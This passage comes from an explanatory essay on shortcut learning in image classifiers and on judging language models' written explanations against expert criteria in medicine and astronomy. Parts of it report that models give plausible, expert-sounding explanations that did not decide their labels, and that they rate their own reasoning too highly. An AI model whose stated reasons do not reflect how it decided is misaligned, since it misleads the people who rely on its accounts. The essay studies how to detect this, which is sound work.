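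### Shortcuts that work at other hospitals

Good performance on outside data would not have shown that the networks avoided shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in radiographs from new hospitals, and pointed out that a COVID-19 classifier could use either as a shortcut on those images.

For a shortcut to work at a new hospital, the classifier must recognise the feature there, and the feature must still be associated with the disease. By the paper's counts, women made up 43.5% of the radiographs in the first dataset's negative collection and 35.8% of those in its mostly positive one. In Valencia, the figures were 50.9% and 43.2%. A classifier that guessed COVID-19 for every man would therefore have an AUC of about 0.54 on both datasets. The shortcut would still work in Valencia, but it would contribute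 very little.

Beam direction would do much more harm. In Valencia, the beam entered from the front in 4.7% of the negative radiographs and 58.1% of the positive ones. In the other dataset, the association was reversed, with figures of 40.0% and roughly 26%. A classifier that learned in Valencia to associate frontal entry with COVID-19 would have an AUC of 0.77 there from this feature alone, but about 0.43 on the other dataset, which is worse than guessing. Testing on the other dataset would therefore expose this shortcut.

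The team also found that differences in patient position carried over from one dataset to the other, so position could account for part of the AUC of 0.76 on outside data. They conclude that genuine signs of disease explain only a minority of the networks' performance. That is plausible, since about half of the performance was lost on outside data and shortcuts may account for some of the rest, but they did not measure how much the signs of disease contributed.

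### Pen marks on skin lesions

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with a violet pen before removing it. If photographs of melanomas contain these marks more often than photographs of harmless moles, a classifier can learn to use the marks. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved for medical use in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images.

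The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without a pen mark and then with one. They also cropped the marked images to remove the mark. Because the same lesions appeared in all three sets, differences between the patients could not explain the results.

| Images | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles called melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
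| Marked | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The false alarms more than tripled, but the AUC fell only slightly, so a researcher who reported only the AUC would have seen little sign of the problem. The AUC depends on the order of the scores, and a mark on every lesion raises all of them. Melanomas can therefore still rank above most harmless moles, even though many of those moles now score above the threshold for a diagnosis.

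Cropping reduced the false alarms well below the number for the unmarked photographs, so it must have done more than remove the ink. It also removed skin, hairs and anything else around the lesion, and it may have changed the lesion's size in the frame. Cropping the unmarked photographs in the same way would separate these effects from the effect of the ink. Comparing the unmarked and marked photographs avoids this problem and is enough to establish that the network relied on the mark.

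Gradient maps also indicated that the blue marks were associated with the false alarms. An outline of the lesion would normally exclude a mark on the skin beside it, so a comparison of regions could catch this artefact.

### The outline of the brain

An artefact is much harder to detect if it lies where experts expect to see the disease. Before training networks on MRI scans of the head, researchers often use software to remove everything except the brain, a step called skull-stripping. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested whether this step gives the network an unintended clue.

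The researchers took 990 scans of 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans of 201 people without it from ADNI, a large American research collection. The groups had similar ages and proportions of men and women, and all scans of one person went into the same part of the data, so that a network could not succeed by recognising people. The researchers prepared eight versions of every scan, four showing the whole head and four showing only the brain. Each set of four had one version with the original grey values and three in which every point was black or white, depending on whether its grey value exceeded a threshold.

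The lowest threshold keeps most of the tissue, so a skull-stripped scan becomes little more than a silhouette of the brain. The team trained up to 30 networks on each version and also tested them on scans from two Austrian studies. The table gives the average AUCs.

| Version of the scan | Whole head, ADNI | Whole head, Austria | Brain only, ADNI | Brain only, Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey values | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
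| Black and white, low threshold | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Black and white, high threshold | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

On the ADNI scans, the silhouette alone gave an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for the complete brain image, so the texture of the tissue added little. Most of the high scores in the team's LRP heatmaps were also along the tissue boundary.

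This is less clearly a shortcut than what the COVID-19 study found. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline contains real medical information. Tinauer and colleagues regard the outline as a potentially unintended cue because skull-stripping creates a sharp edge there. But a network that used that edge to estimate the brain's size would be using a sign that doctors accept.

The Austrian scans are better evidence that the processing contributed. Skull-stripping raised the AUC for grey images from 0.71 to 0.82 on the ADNI scans, but only from 0.72 to 0.73 on the Austrian ones. Tinauer and colleagues also counted the points that remained in each image. The counts were similar in the two sets of scans for whole heads but differed for skull-stripped brains, by an amount that depended on whether the people had the disease.

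Skull-stripping can't explain everything, because accuracy on two of the black-and-white versions of the whole head also fell to near chance in Austria. The Austrian patients came from one study and the people without the disease from another, so differences between the studies could have affected the results, as they could in the COVID-19 datasets. To isolate the effect of skull-stripping, researchers could process the same scans with several skull-stripping programs and check whether a network's answers change.

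A comparison of regions also would not have shown whether the network was responding to shrinkage or to the way the software had drawn the brain's edge. A neurologist who outlined the areas where the brain shrinks would include parts of its surface, and a heatmap highlighting the contour would overlap with them in either case.

### Sorting heatmaps to find unsuspected artefacts

In each of these studies, the researchers had an artefact in mind or could recognise one when they saw it. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, looks for unsuspected ones by sorting many heatmaps into groups. It is the method with which Lapuschkin and colleagues found the padding around the aeroplane pictures. Tinauer and colleagues applied it in five steps:

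1. Compute a heatmap for every image.
2. Shrink the images and heatmaps so that small differences in detail matter less.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, and group the images in the same way.
4. Choose the number of groups from the data, and average the heatmaps in each group.
5. Plot the heatmaps as points on a plane, with similar ones close together, to see how the groups relate.

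Spectral clustering starts from a similarity wᵢⱼ for each pair of heatmaps i and j. If W is the table of these similarities and D is a table with each heatmap's total similarity on the diagonal, the method computes:

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

It then finds the eigenvalues of L, which describe how the heatmaps are connected. Each completely separate group produces one eigenvalue of zero, and weak links between groups raise all but one of these zeros slightly. The method looks for a large gap between the small eigenvalues and the rest.

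Suppose two heatmaps of aeroplanes highlight the aircraft and two highlight the border. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between heatmaps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, so the method finds two groups. A person who looks at the average heatmap of each group will see that one group highlights the border.

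Grouping the heatmaps lets people inspect a few averages instead of thousands of heatmaps. An odd strategy that affects 2% of the images might not appear in a small random sample, but it can form its own group. People still have to judge whether a group is a problem. For example, one group might contain galaxies seen from the side and another galaxies seen from above, and there could be good reasons for a classifier to treat them differently.

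SpRAy works best if an artefact stays in the same place. Two heatmaps that highlight a marker in opposite corners have little in common when compared point by point, so they may end up in different groups. An artefact spread over the whole image is even harder to detect. If noise in an image adds nearly the same amount to every score in its heatmap, the heatmap keeps the same pattern and the grouping may not change.

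The groups can also reflect the images more than the classifier. In the experiments by Clark and colleagues, heatmaps highlighted a watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it. SpRAy could easily put such heatmaps into their own group, suggesting a shortcut that didn't exist. Grouping the images as well gives a partial check. If the heatmaps form the same groups as the images, they may add no information about the classifier, but a group that appears only among the heatmaps is more likely to come from the classifier.

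In the 2022 paper *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted artefacts, then tested whether explanations would reveal the artefacts to someone who did not know what to look for. Attribution maps, concept vectors and a method that ranks training examples were all ineffective, particularly for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

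The success with the aeroplanes is consistent with this, because the padding was in a fixed place and easy to recognise in an average map. But finding nothing suspicious in the groups is weak evidence that a classifier is free of artefacts. To find artefacts that spread over the whole image, researchers need to think about how the data was produced and then test the likely candidates.

### Artefacts in sky surveys

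Sky surveys differ in exposure time, sharpness, colour filters and processing, so astronomers have many possible artefacts to consider. If a team took its barred galaxies from one survey and its unbarred galaxies from another, its dataset would have the same design as the COVID-19 datasets, and a classifier could label the galaxies correctly by recognising which survey each image came from.

An artefact can also arise within a single survey. Many surveys image some parts of the sky more often than others, and averaging four exposures instead of using one halves the random noise. Experts can see faint bars more easily in the less noisy images, so they will label more of those galaxies as barred. The noise level then correlates with the label, though it is unrelated to the galaxies themselves, and a classifier could use the noise in the empty sky to predict the label.

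Distance has a similar effect. A bar 16,000 light-years long spans about 10 arcseconds in a galaxy 330 million light-years away, but only 2 arcseconds at five times that distance. The atmosphere typically blurs images taken from the ground by about 1 arcsecond, so the more distant bar may look like a slightly stretched bulge. An astronomer who labels a galaxy as unbarred whenever no bar is visible, as van den Bergh did, will use that label more often for distant galaxies. A classifier could then learn to label small, blurred galaxies as unbarred.

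In this case the artefact affects the labels as well as the images. Testing the classifier on more labels from the same astronomer would not reveal the problem, because the test set would contain the same error. Researchers would need labels from sharper images of the same galaxies, for example from a space telescope.

Searches for supernovae have their own artefacts. Astronomers subtract an earlier image of the sky from a new one so that anything that has brightened stands out. If the two images are slightly misaligned, a star whose brightness has not changed leaves a bright spot beside a dark one. A classifier that separates real events from false ones should use this pattern, because specialists do.

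The training examples are a bigger risk. Real events are rare, so teams often add simulated ones to telescope images. If most examples labelled real are simulated while the false alarms come straight from the telescope, the classifier may learn to recognise the simulation, perhaps because the added spots are too smooth or too perfectly centred. These traces are in the same pixels as the event, so a heatmap would match an astronomer's outline almost perfectly, even though the classifier might miss real supernovae.

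Training on simulated galaxies carries the same risk if the simulated images lack features of real telescope images, such as neighbouring stars, faulty pixels and uneven background light. A classifier that hasn't been trained to ignore these features may respond to them unpredictably.

The detection mark in Kendiukhov's experiment on AION-1 is also a product of survey processing. The mark was a separate input from the image, so a heatmap of the image could not have shown that the network depended on the mark.

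### Testing the data for shortcuts

Before examining a classifier, researchers can train a separate one on only the suspected artefact and see whether it can predict the class. Researchers did this with the silent parts of the speech recordings. For galaxies, astronomers could train a network on patches of empty sky beside each one. If the network could tell which patches came from beside barred galaxies, something about the observations would be correlated with the label.

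*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applies this idea to artefacts that affect a whole radiograph. Its "detectives" are classifiers, each certified to respond to one kind of shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective's AUC for separating the two classes differs significantly from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 radiographs, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

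A positive result shows only that a classifier could use the artefact, because the classifier may have learned to use something else. A negative result applies only to the kinds of shortcut for which there is a detector.

### Testing the classifier for reliance

Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on an artefact by inserting it into images that lack it, as in the experiments with pen marks and laterality markers. This also works for artefacts that affect the whole image, such as noise and blur. Suppose one survey has a noise level of 3 units and another has 5. The squares of independent noise levels add, so adding noise of √(5² − 3²), or 4 units, to the cleaner images makes the levels equal. Blur follows the same rule if it has a bell-shaped profile. To match an image with a blur of 0.6 arcseconds to one with 1.0, researchers blur it by a further 0.8 arcseconds. They should do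 this before adding noise, because blurring also smooths any noise already in the image.

Researchers can add noise or blur to galaxy images and compare the classifier's output for each galaxy before and after the change. A fall in the "barred" output may not be evidence of a shortcut, because the noise or blur may have hidden the bar. As a control, astronomers can classify the altered images too. If they still see the bar and the classifier doesn't, the classifier depends on image quality in a way that the astronomers don't.

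Artefacts are often hard to remove, and removing them can leave a new trace. A common precaution with radiographs is to blank out everything except the lungs, which removes markers and shoulders. A heatmap will then stay inside the lungs whatever the network has learned, so its agreement with a radiologist's outline is much weaker evidence that the network relies on the features radiologists use. Blanking also leaves differences in sharpness and contrast, and it gives the lungs an artificial edge, as skull-stripping does to the brain.

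A classifier can focus on the same regions as experts and still rely on an artefact. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux separated the lungs from the rest of the radiograph before classifying it. Their LRP maps highlighted areas that radiologists had also identified as potentially important for COVID-19, but their experiments still indicated a bias in the database.

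Researchers can balance an artefact without editing any images. They either choose a test set in which the artefact is equally common in every class, or calculate accuracy separately for images with and without it. Clark and colleagues used the first method for their watermark. If the artefact identifies the source of the data, balancing requires every source to contain every class. Neither of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets allowed a proper test of this kind, because three of their four collections contained only one class.

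Training on a single source is a way to balance the data from the start. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* compared this with training on a combination of datasets, for several networks. Networks trained on the combination had a precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) of 0.94 to 1.00 on images from the same combination, but only 0.10 to 0.61 on images from elsewhere. Networks trained on one source had a precision of 0.65 to 0.72 on images from that source and 0.58 to 0.82 on images from elsewhere. The single-source networks scored much lower in the usual test, on images from the training source, but those scores were a far better guide to how the networks would perform at another hospital.

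Testing on outside data is most informative when the artefact is related to the class differently there, as beam direction was in the COVID-19 datasets. A large drop in accuracy then supports the suspicion that the classifier relies on the artefact, though researchers still have to rule out changes in the labels or in the difficulty of the images. If the relation is the same in both datasets, the shortcut will still work and the test will miss it.

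Several telescopes often observe the same part of the sky, so astronomers can give a classifier two images of one galaxy from different surveys. This changes the instrument while keeping the galaxy the same. If the classifier's answer changes although the galaxy's bar is visible in both images, the instrument or the processing is influencing it. If the answers agree for many galaxies, artefacts that differ between the two surveys are probably unimportant. The test would miss an artefact that both surveys share, such as the placement of every galaxy in the centre of its image.

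## Written explanations judged by expert criteria

The classifiers in the earlier examples give only a class or a score, so researchers have to compute a map to find out what influenced it. A language model, which is a network trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, can also produce a written explanation. Many language models accept images too. If one labels a galaxy as barred and adds that a straight band of stars crosses the centre, astronomers can compare the explanation directly with their criterion. The explanation also includes a property, straightness, that a heatmap can't show. But a model can produce such an explanation whether or not straightness affected the label.

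### Real and bogus transients

Searches for supernovae turn up many candidates that are only image flaws, which astronomers call bogus. Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025), in *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to separate real from bogus candidates in three sky surveys. For each candidate, Gemini received a new image, an older reference image and the difference between them. It had to choose a label and describe the features that led to it.

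The team prompted Gemini with written instructions and 15 examples from the survey in question, each with its three images, the correct label and a description by astronomers. They did not train the model for this task.

| | ATLAS | MeerLICHT | Pan-STARRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.9% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| Precision | 88.5% | 87.7% | 95.4% |
| Share of real transients found | 94.5% | 98.7% | 93.1% |

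Convolutional networks commonly exceed 98% accuracy on this task, but they need far more labelled examples. Gemini's accuracy on MeerLICHT fell by only 0.5 percentage points when it was given 12 examples instead of 15, and by 6.9 points when it was given three.

Twelve astronomers rated Gemini's descriptions of 200 random MeerLICHT candidates from 0 (a complete hallucination) to 5 (perfectly coherent). The average rating was above 4, and the raters agreed completely on about 120 of the candidates. Descriptions tended to get higher ratings when the accompanying label was correct.

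These ratings measure how well a description fits the images, and an accurate description can still leave out whatever decided the label. The prompt also supplied the criteria: a real source is circular and about 5 to 10 pixels across, a source can't be negative in the new or reference image, and misaligned images leave a "yin-yang" pattern of white and black. The astronomers' example descriptions applied the same rules, so Gemini could write like an expert by following the wording of the prompt. The instructions may also have made it use the criteria to decide the label, as the team intended, but the ratings can't show whether they did.

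Gemini also rated its own descriptions, and gave lower ratings to those with wrong labels. When the team added some of these low-rated cases to the examples, accuracy on MeerLICHT rose from 93.4% to 96.7%. About six months later, the team repeated the original experiment through the same service. Google had updated the model without changing its name, and accuracy was now 96.2% without the extra cases. Findings about why such a model gives its answers may likewise apply only to the version tested.

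### How T-FIX scores an explanation

Asking astronomers to rate every description takes a lot of their time. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, use a language model to compare explanations with a list of expert criteria instead. T-FIX applies the idea behind FIXScore, which grades regions, to text. It covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. The supernova task again has 14 classes, but a model receives each light curve as a plot. The list for this task has seven criteria:

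1. An unbroken stretch of measurable light confirms that something real happened.
2. The rates at which the object brightens and fades help to identify its class.
3. The size of the change separates explosions from weaker variation.
4. The duration separates short events from long ones.
5. Regular repetition points to a pulsating star or a pair of stars that eclipse each other.
6. A second peak or shoulder in red or near-infrared light is typical of type Ia supernovae.
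7. Smooth trends, such as a plateau or a steady decline, help to separate types of supernova.

An evaluator model, GPT-5-mini, scores each explanation in four stages:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges any that repeat the same evidence.
2. It removes claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the answer. About 77% of claims remain.
3. For each criterion, it gathers the related claims into a group and labels the match complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). A claim can belong to several groups.
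4. Each claim gets the highest score among its groups, and the final score is the average over all the claims.

If n is the number of claims after the first stage, then:

ClaimAlign(i) = highest ExpertAlign(k) among the criteria k whose groups contain claim i, or 0 if there are none

T-FIXscore = (1/n) Σᵢ ClaimAlign(i)

Removed claims still count towards n, with a score of 0. Havaldar and colleagues added the grouping after experts pointed out that some criteria need several claims together. One rule for sepsis, for example, requires at least two abnormal signs, so a fever alone doesn't satisfy it.

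### A supernova explanation scored by hand

Suppose a model labels an object as a type Ia supernova and gives this explanation: "The object brightens to a peak in two weeks and then fades over two months. This fast rise and slow decline suggest a supernova. A second, lower peak appears in the near-infrared filter. The brightness eventually declines in every filter. The host galaxy is elliptical."

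The second sentence repeats the first, so the evaluator finds five claims: the rise, the fading, the second peak, the decline in every filter and the type of host galaxy. It removes the last one, because the plot contains no information about the galaxy. It might then group and score the other four like this:

| Criterion | Claims in the group | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of brightening and fading | Rise, fading | 1 |
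| Duration | Rise, fading | 0.5 |
| Second peak | Second peak | 1 |
| Smooth trends | Fading, decline in every filter | 0.5 |

The other three criteria have no claims. The rise and the fading each score 1, because only a claim's best match counts. The second peak scores 1, the decline in every filter 0.5 and the host galaxy 0:

T-FIXscore = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.70

Some of these labels are debatable. The evaluator gave full marks to a similar claim about a decline at all wavelengths, but the supernova experts considered it only a partial match because other kinds of transient fade in the same way. Giving that group full marks here would raise the score to 0.80.

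Deleting the last two sentences would raise the score to 1, even though the explanation would cover fewer criteria. FIXScore gives zero to every pixel that no group covers, but T-FIX doesn't penalize an explanation for leaving out a criterion. The formula also doesn't check whether the label is right. If the object were another kind of supernova, the same explanation could still score 0.70.

### Scores by field and accuracy

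The revised paper reports results for six models accessed in January 2026. Each model answered 100 questions per task with each of four prompts, which ranged from a plain request for an explanation to instructions to break the problem into smaller questions. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores among these 24 combinations of model and prompt.

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
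| Mass maps | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Supernovae | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Politeness | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Emotion | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Sepsis | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The more elaborate prompts did not consistently help. Havaldar and colleagues take the lower scores in medicine as a sign that clinical reasoning is harder for these models. The medical criteria may also be stricter. The sepsis list specifies an age over 65, so a claim that "advanced age" is a risk factor counts as only a partial match, whereas many of the supernova criteria contain no numbers.

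High scores did not require correct answers. These are the results for the supernova task with the plain prompt:

| Model | T-FIX score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.89 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.85 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.63 | 4% |

With 14 classes of roughly equal size, guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Most claims in Claude Opus 4.5's explanations matched criteria astronomers use to tell these classes apart, yet its labels were hardly better than guesses. The model may have misread the plots, applied the criteria badly or chosen its labels without using them.

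Across all the tasks, Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent correlation between score and accuracy. They conclude that the two are largely independent, which is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. They calculate that 100 examples give an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2. The two columns in the supernova table have a correlation of about 0.65, though six models are too few to establish a trend.

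### Who wrote the criteria and who checked the scores

The team also used a language model, OpenAI's o3, to search the literature and draft a list of criteria for each task. Ten experts then removed mistakes, added missing criteria and refined the wording, but left about 90% of the proposed criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but it is also easier to approve a sensible list than to notice what it lacks. A fairer test would be to have other experts write their own lists without seeing the draft. Models trained on the same textbooks and papers may also easily repeat criteria that another model drew from those sources.

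Experts may not know all the cues they use, so even a list they wrote might not describe how they decide. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) tried to make language models match the judgements of nine experts who evaluated proposals. Giving the models explicit criteria did not consistently help, which suggests that written rules don't fully capture expert judgement. Evaluating a proposal is more subjective than classifying a light curve, though, so the problem may be smaller in astronomy.

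Researchers can instead compare a model's explanation with an expert's explanation of the same case. *LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction in Lung Cancer* (2026) did this for patients facing lung surgery. A language model used as a judge rated the best model's remarks as completely aligned with the surgeon's in 43.5% of cases. The judge was a smaller model from the same DeepSeek family as the best model, so its ratings may have been biased towards a familiar style. Thoracic surgeons also compared the explanations and found many of the models' remarks at least as clear as those written by surgeons.

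Havaldar and colleagues checked T-FIX's evaluator on 35 explanations, five from each task, containing 295 claims in total. Six annotators, two per explanation, marked each stage as correct, partly correct or wrong. Average accuracy was 94% for splitting the text into claims, 87% for filtering and grouping, and 92% for scoring the match with the criteria.

The annotators were doctoral students in machine learning and authors of the paper. Domain experts had taught them how to judge the explanations, but they were checking a system they had helped to build. Cohen's kappa, the counterpart of Fleiss' kappa for two annotators, was 0.72 for splitting but only about 0.40 for the other stages. The annotators marked the evaluator's answers without first scoring the explanations themselves, which could have made them more lenient. In separate interviews, the experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task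 and largely agreed with the evaluator.

The scores vary considerably with the evaluator. GPT-5.2-Pro's explanations of mass maps scored 0.90 with GPT-5-mini as evaluator, 0.75 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.65 with a small Qwen model. All three evaluators ranked the two Claude models last on that task, so the rankings are more reliable than the scores.

### AstroAlertBench

*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,500 alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey that automatically issues a notice when something in the sky changes. There were 300 alerts from each of five classes: supernovae, variable stars, asteroids, bogus detections and active galactic nuclei, which are galaxy centres where a black hole is drawing in matter. For each alert, the models received three images and 19 measurements. They had to restate six measurements, give their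 main evidence, defend an interpretation, discuss an alternative and then choose a class.

All 13 model configurations restated the measurements perfectly. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning chose the correct class most often, at 60.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 51.1%. Guessing would give 20%. Every configuration recognised fewer than 8% of the active galactic nuclei, which they mostly labelled as variable stars. The "correct" classes came from ALeRCE, an existing system with its own image classifier, so these figures measure agreement with another classifier.

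For a human baseline, five astronomers classified the same 15 alerts and could answer "Don't know". They gave the expected class in 23 of 75 answers, or 31%. The best astronomer got 7 of 15 and the weakest got 2. Claude Opus 4.7 got 8, but a difference of one alert is too small to show that it is better than the best astronomer.

The astronomers' low score doesn't necessarily mean they classify alerts badly. They saw each object only at its first detection, without the later measurements they would normally want. About a third of the 15 alerts were active galactic nuclei, the class the models almost never recognised. The paper's class counts for these alerts add up to 16, so at least one is wrong. A majority of the five astronomers agreed on the expected class for only four alerts. With so little agreement, the baseline is a weak standard for judging either the models' answers or their reasons.

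The models also rated their own reasoning from 0 to 5. Eleven of the 13 configurations gave themselves an average of at least 4 on more than 90% of the alerts, and the more accurate ones tended to rate themselves lower. The team then asked some models to reconsider 35 alerts on which they had rated themselves low. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its ratings but didn't change any of the classes it had assigned.

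The astronomers graded the models' written explanations for one difficult alert, an asteroid. Their grades had practically no correlation with the models' self-ratings (−0.02 across 12 configurations). Claude Opus 4.7 got 4.60 from the astronomers and gave itself 4.00, while the smaller Qwen3.5-35B got 2.80 and gave itself 4.50.

Both models cited nearly the same facts. The source looked like a point, the survey had detected it only once in the 1,489 times it covered that position, and the nearest catalogued object was 24 arcseconds away. Claude concluded that the source was an asteroid, which would have moved into view, while Qwen concluded that it was a variable star, because it looked like a star. Models can cite nearly the same expert evidence and reach different answers, so the features they cite don't show how they chose a class.

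*The Great Chat in the Sky* (October 2026) suggests that part of the difficulty comes from how models receive the data. It introduces AstroBridge, a version of the small language model Qwen 3.5 9B that takes in astronomical measurements directly. On light curves of transients, AstroBridge reached a macro F1 of 52%, compared with 33% for the original Qwen model when it was given a plot and 26% when it was given a table of numbers. Macro F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, averaged over classes. T-FIX also supplied its light curves as plots, which may have contributed to the low accuracy on supernovae. Three other language models judged AstroBridge's image captions by choosing the better of two, which doesn't test whether the captions agree with expert criteria or whether the model relies on the features that experts use.

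### Reciting a criterion and relying on it

T-FIX compares an explanation with a list of criteria, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it measures plausibility. Havaldar and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quality. But they suggest that a low score may mean the explanation relies on features experts consider irrelevant. This is evidence about the model's own features only if the explanation is faithful.

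A language model writes each word on the basis of what comes before it, so an explanation written after an answer can't have influenced that answer. The supernova prompt in T-FIX requires the label on the first line and the explanation on the second, and Stoppa and colleagues also listed the label before the explanation in their output format. Some models reason at length before they answer, though, and that reasoning could have affected both the label and the explanation. Chen and colleagues put the reasons first, which allows the reasons to influence the class but doesn't ensure that they do.

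*Walk the Talk?* (2025) proposes a direct measure of whether a model's stated reasons match what changes its answer. The measure compares two quantities for each concept in a question. The causal effect is how much the answer changes when researchers change that concept in the input. The explanation-implied effect is the probability that the model's explanations for the original and changed questions cite the concept as an influence. A faithful model often cites concepts with large effects and seldom cites those with negligible effects.

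With invented numbers, the results for a classifier of real and bogus transients might look like this:

| Feature | Explanations that cite it | Answers that change when it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Circular shape | 95% | 10% |
| Negative light in the new image | 60% | 55% |
| Yin-yang pattern | 40% | 35% |
| Noise level | 0% | 40% |

T-FIX could give these explanations a high score because all three features they cite are expert criteria. But the model rarely relies on shape, which it cites most, and often relies on noise, which it never cites. The correlation between the two columns is −0.53.

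Other tests change the explanation instead of the input. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) gives a model only the written explanation and asks it the original question. A model then edits the explanation to support a different answer, and the test checks whether the prediction changes to match. If "circular" were changed to "elongated" in a description of a transient, the model would probably change its answer to "bogus". This would show that the text supports the label, but not that the shape in the image affected the original answer.

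Tests of faithfulness can be wrong. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) checks them by editing what a model has learned, so that researchers know which of two explanations is faithful, and counting how often a test ranks that one higher. Choosing at random would be right half the time. Astronomers could do something similar on a small scale by instructing a model to follow an arbitrary rule, such as calling a candidate bogus if another star is visible, and checking whether their test detects the model's reliance on that star.

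### Editing the feature that the explanation cites

None of the three astronomy studies of written explanations changed a cited feature in the images to see whether the answer changed. This test would be feasible for transients. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes adding artificial sources to survey images as a well-established technique, but notes that bogus detections are varied and hard to imitate. Researchers could therefore start with an artificial source that looks real and change one property at a time, without reproducing a complete artefact.

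Suppose a model calls a candidate real and cites its circular shape. To test whether shape matters, researchers need a round source and an elongated one with the same brightness. If a source has a bell-shaped profile with widths w₁ and w₂ along its two axes, then:

total light = 2π × peak brightness × w₁ × w₂

A source with widths of 2w and w is clearly elongated. If a round source has both widths equal to √2w, the product of its widths is also 2w², so the two sources can have the same peak brightness and total light. Researchers would add each source to the same patches of sky, recompute the difference images and run the model several times on each version, because its answers can vary between runs.

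If the model called the round source real and circular, its response to the elongated one could be any of these:

| | New explanation mentions the elongation | New explanation still cites a circular shape |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes to bogus | The model relies on shape and reports it | The model relies on shape but misdescribes it |
| Label stays real | The model detects the shape but doesn't rely on it here | The model recites the criterion, or the change was too small to detect |

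If the model still labels an elongated source "real", shape may nevertheless affect its labels in other cases. One of several signs of a real source may be enough for that label, just as one end of the bar was enough for the toy classifier. Researchers should therefore combine the elongation with other changes, such as a yin-yang pattern in the difference image, and repeat the test with stronger elongation.

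Researchers should also change features that the explanations never mention. For example, Stoppa and colleagues marked each candidate with a red circle. A slightly thicker circle should not change the label, and a little extra noise should not either, as long as astronomers can still classify the source. If either changes the label, the model relies on something its explanations don't mention, and comparing those explanations with expert criteria would not have revealed it.

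## When the model and the experts disagree

Suppose a classifier recognises barred galaxies accurately, but its heatmaps highlight the spiral arms instead of the bar. Whether this is a problem depends partly on how the class is defined. Experts look for a bar, and having a bar is also what makes a galaxy barred, so a classifier that uses anything else is inferring the bar from something that usually accompanies it. If it used redness, for example, it would tend to miss blue bars, and astronomers couldn't use its catalogue to find out how many bars are blue.

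Melanoma is different because a pathologist confirms it by examining the tissue. The signs that dermatologists look for on the skin are only clues, and a classifier might find other clues that work as well or better. Requiring the classifier to agree with dermatologists could make it less accurate.

### Four explanations of a mismatch

Müller and colleagues give three reasons for a mismatch, which correspond to a shortcut, an unfaithful map, and a mistake in the experts' labels or criterion. A fourth possible reason is that the classifier has found a valid feature that experts don't use. More than one reason may apply at once. The map can look the same in every case, so researchers need other evidence to tell which reasons apply.

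| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful map | Edit the highlighted region and the experts' region separately | The output depends on the experts' region and not on the highlighted one |
| Shortcut | Make the suspected artefact equally common in every class | Accuracy falls |
| Wrong label or criterion | Ask specialists to reclassify disputed cases from better data, without seeing the classifier's answers | The new labels agree with the classifier |
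| Valid new feature | Use the feature to predict an outcome that the experts did not supply, in data from several sources | It improves on predictions made from the experts' criterion alone |

It makes sense to test the map first, because the apparent disagreement may come from an error in the map. A shortcut and a valid new feature are the hardest explanations to tell apart. Both can lie outside the region experts use, and editing either one changes the output, but only the valid feature is part of the phenomenon being studied. Testing on data from other hospitals helps, but some shortcuts work there too.

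If experts supplied all the labels, high accuracy shows only that the classifier can predict their judgments. To show that it has found something they missed, researchers need an outcome measured independently of those judgments, such as how long a patient lived.

### Galaxies on which the networks and volunteers disagreed

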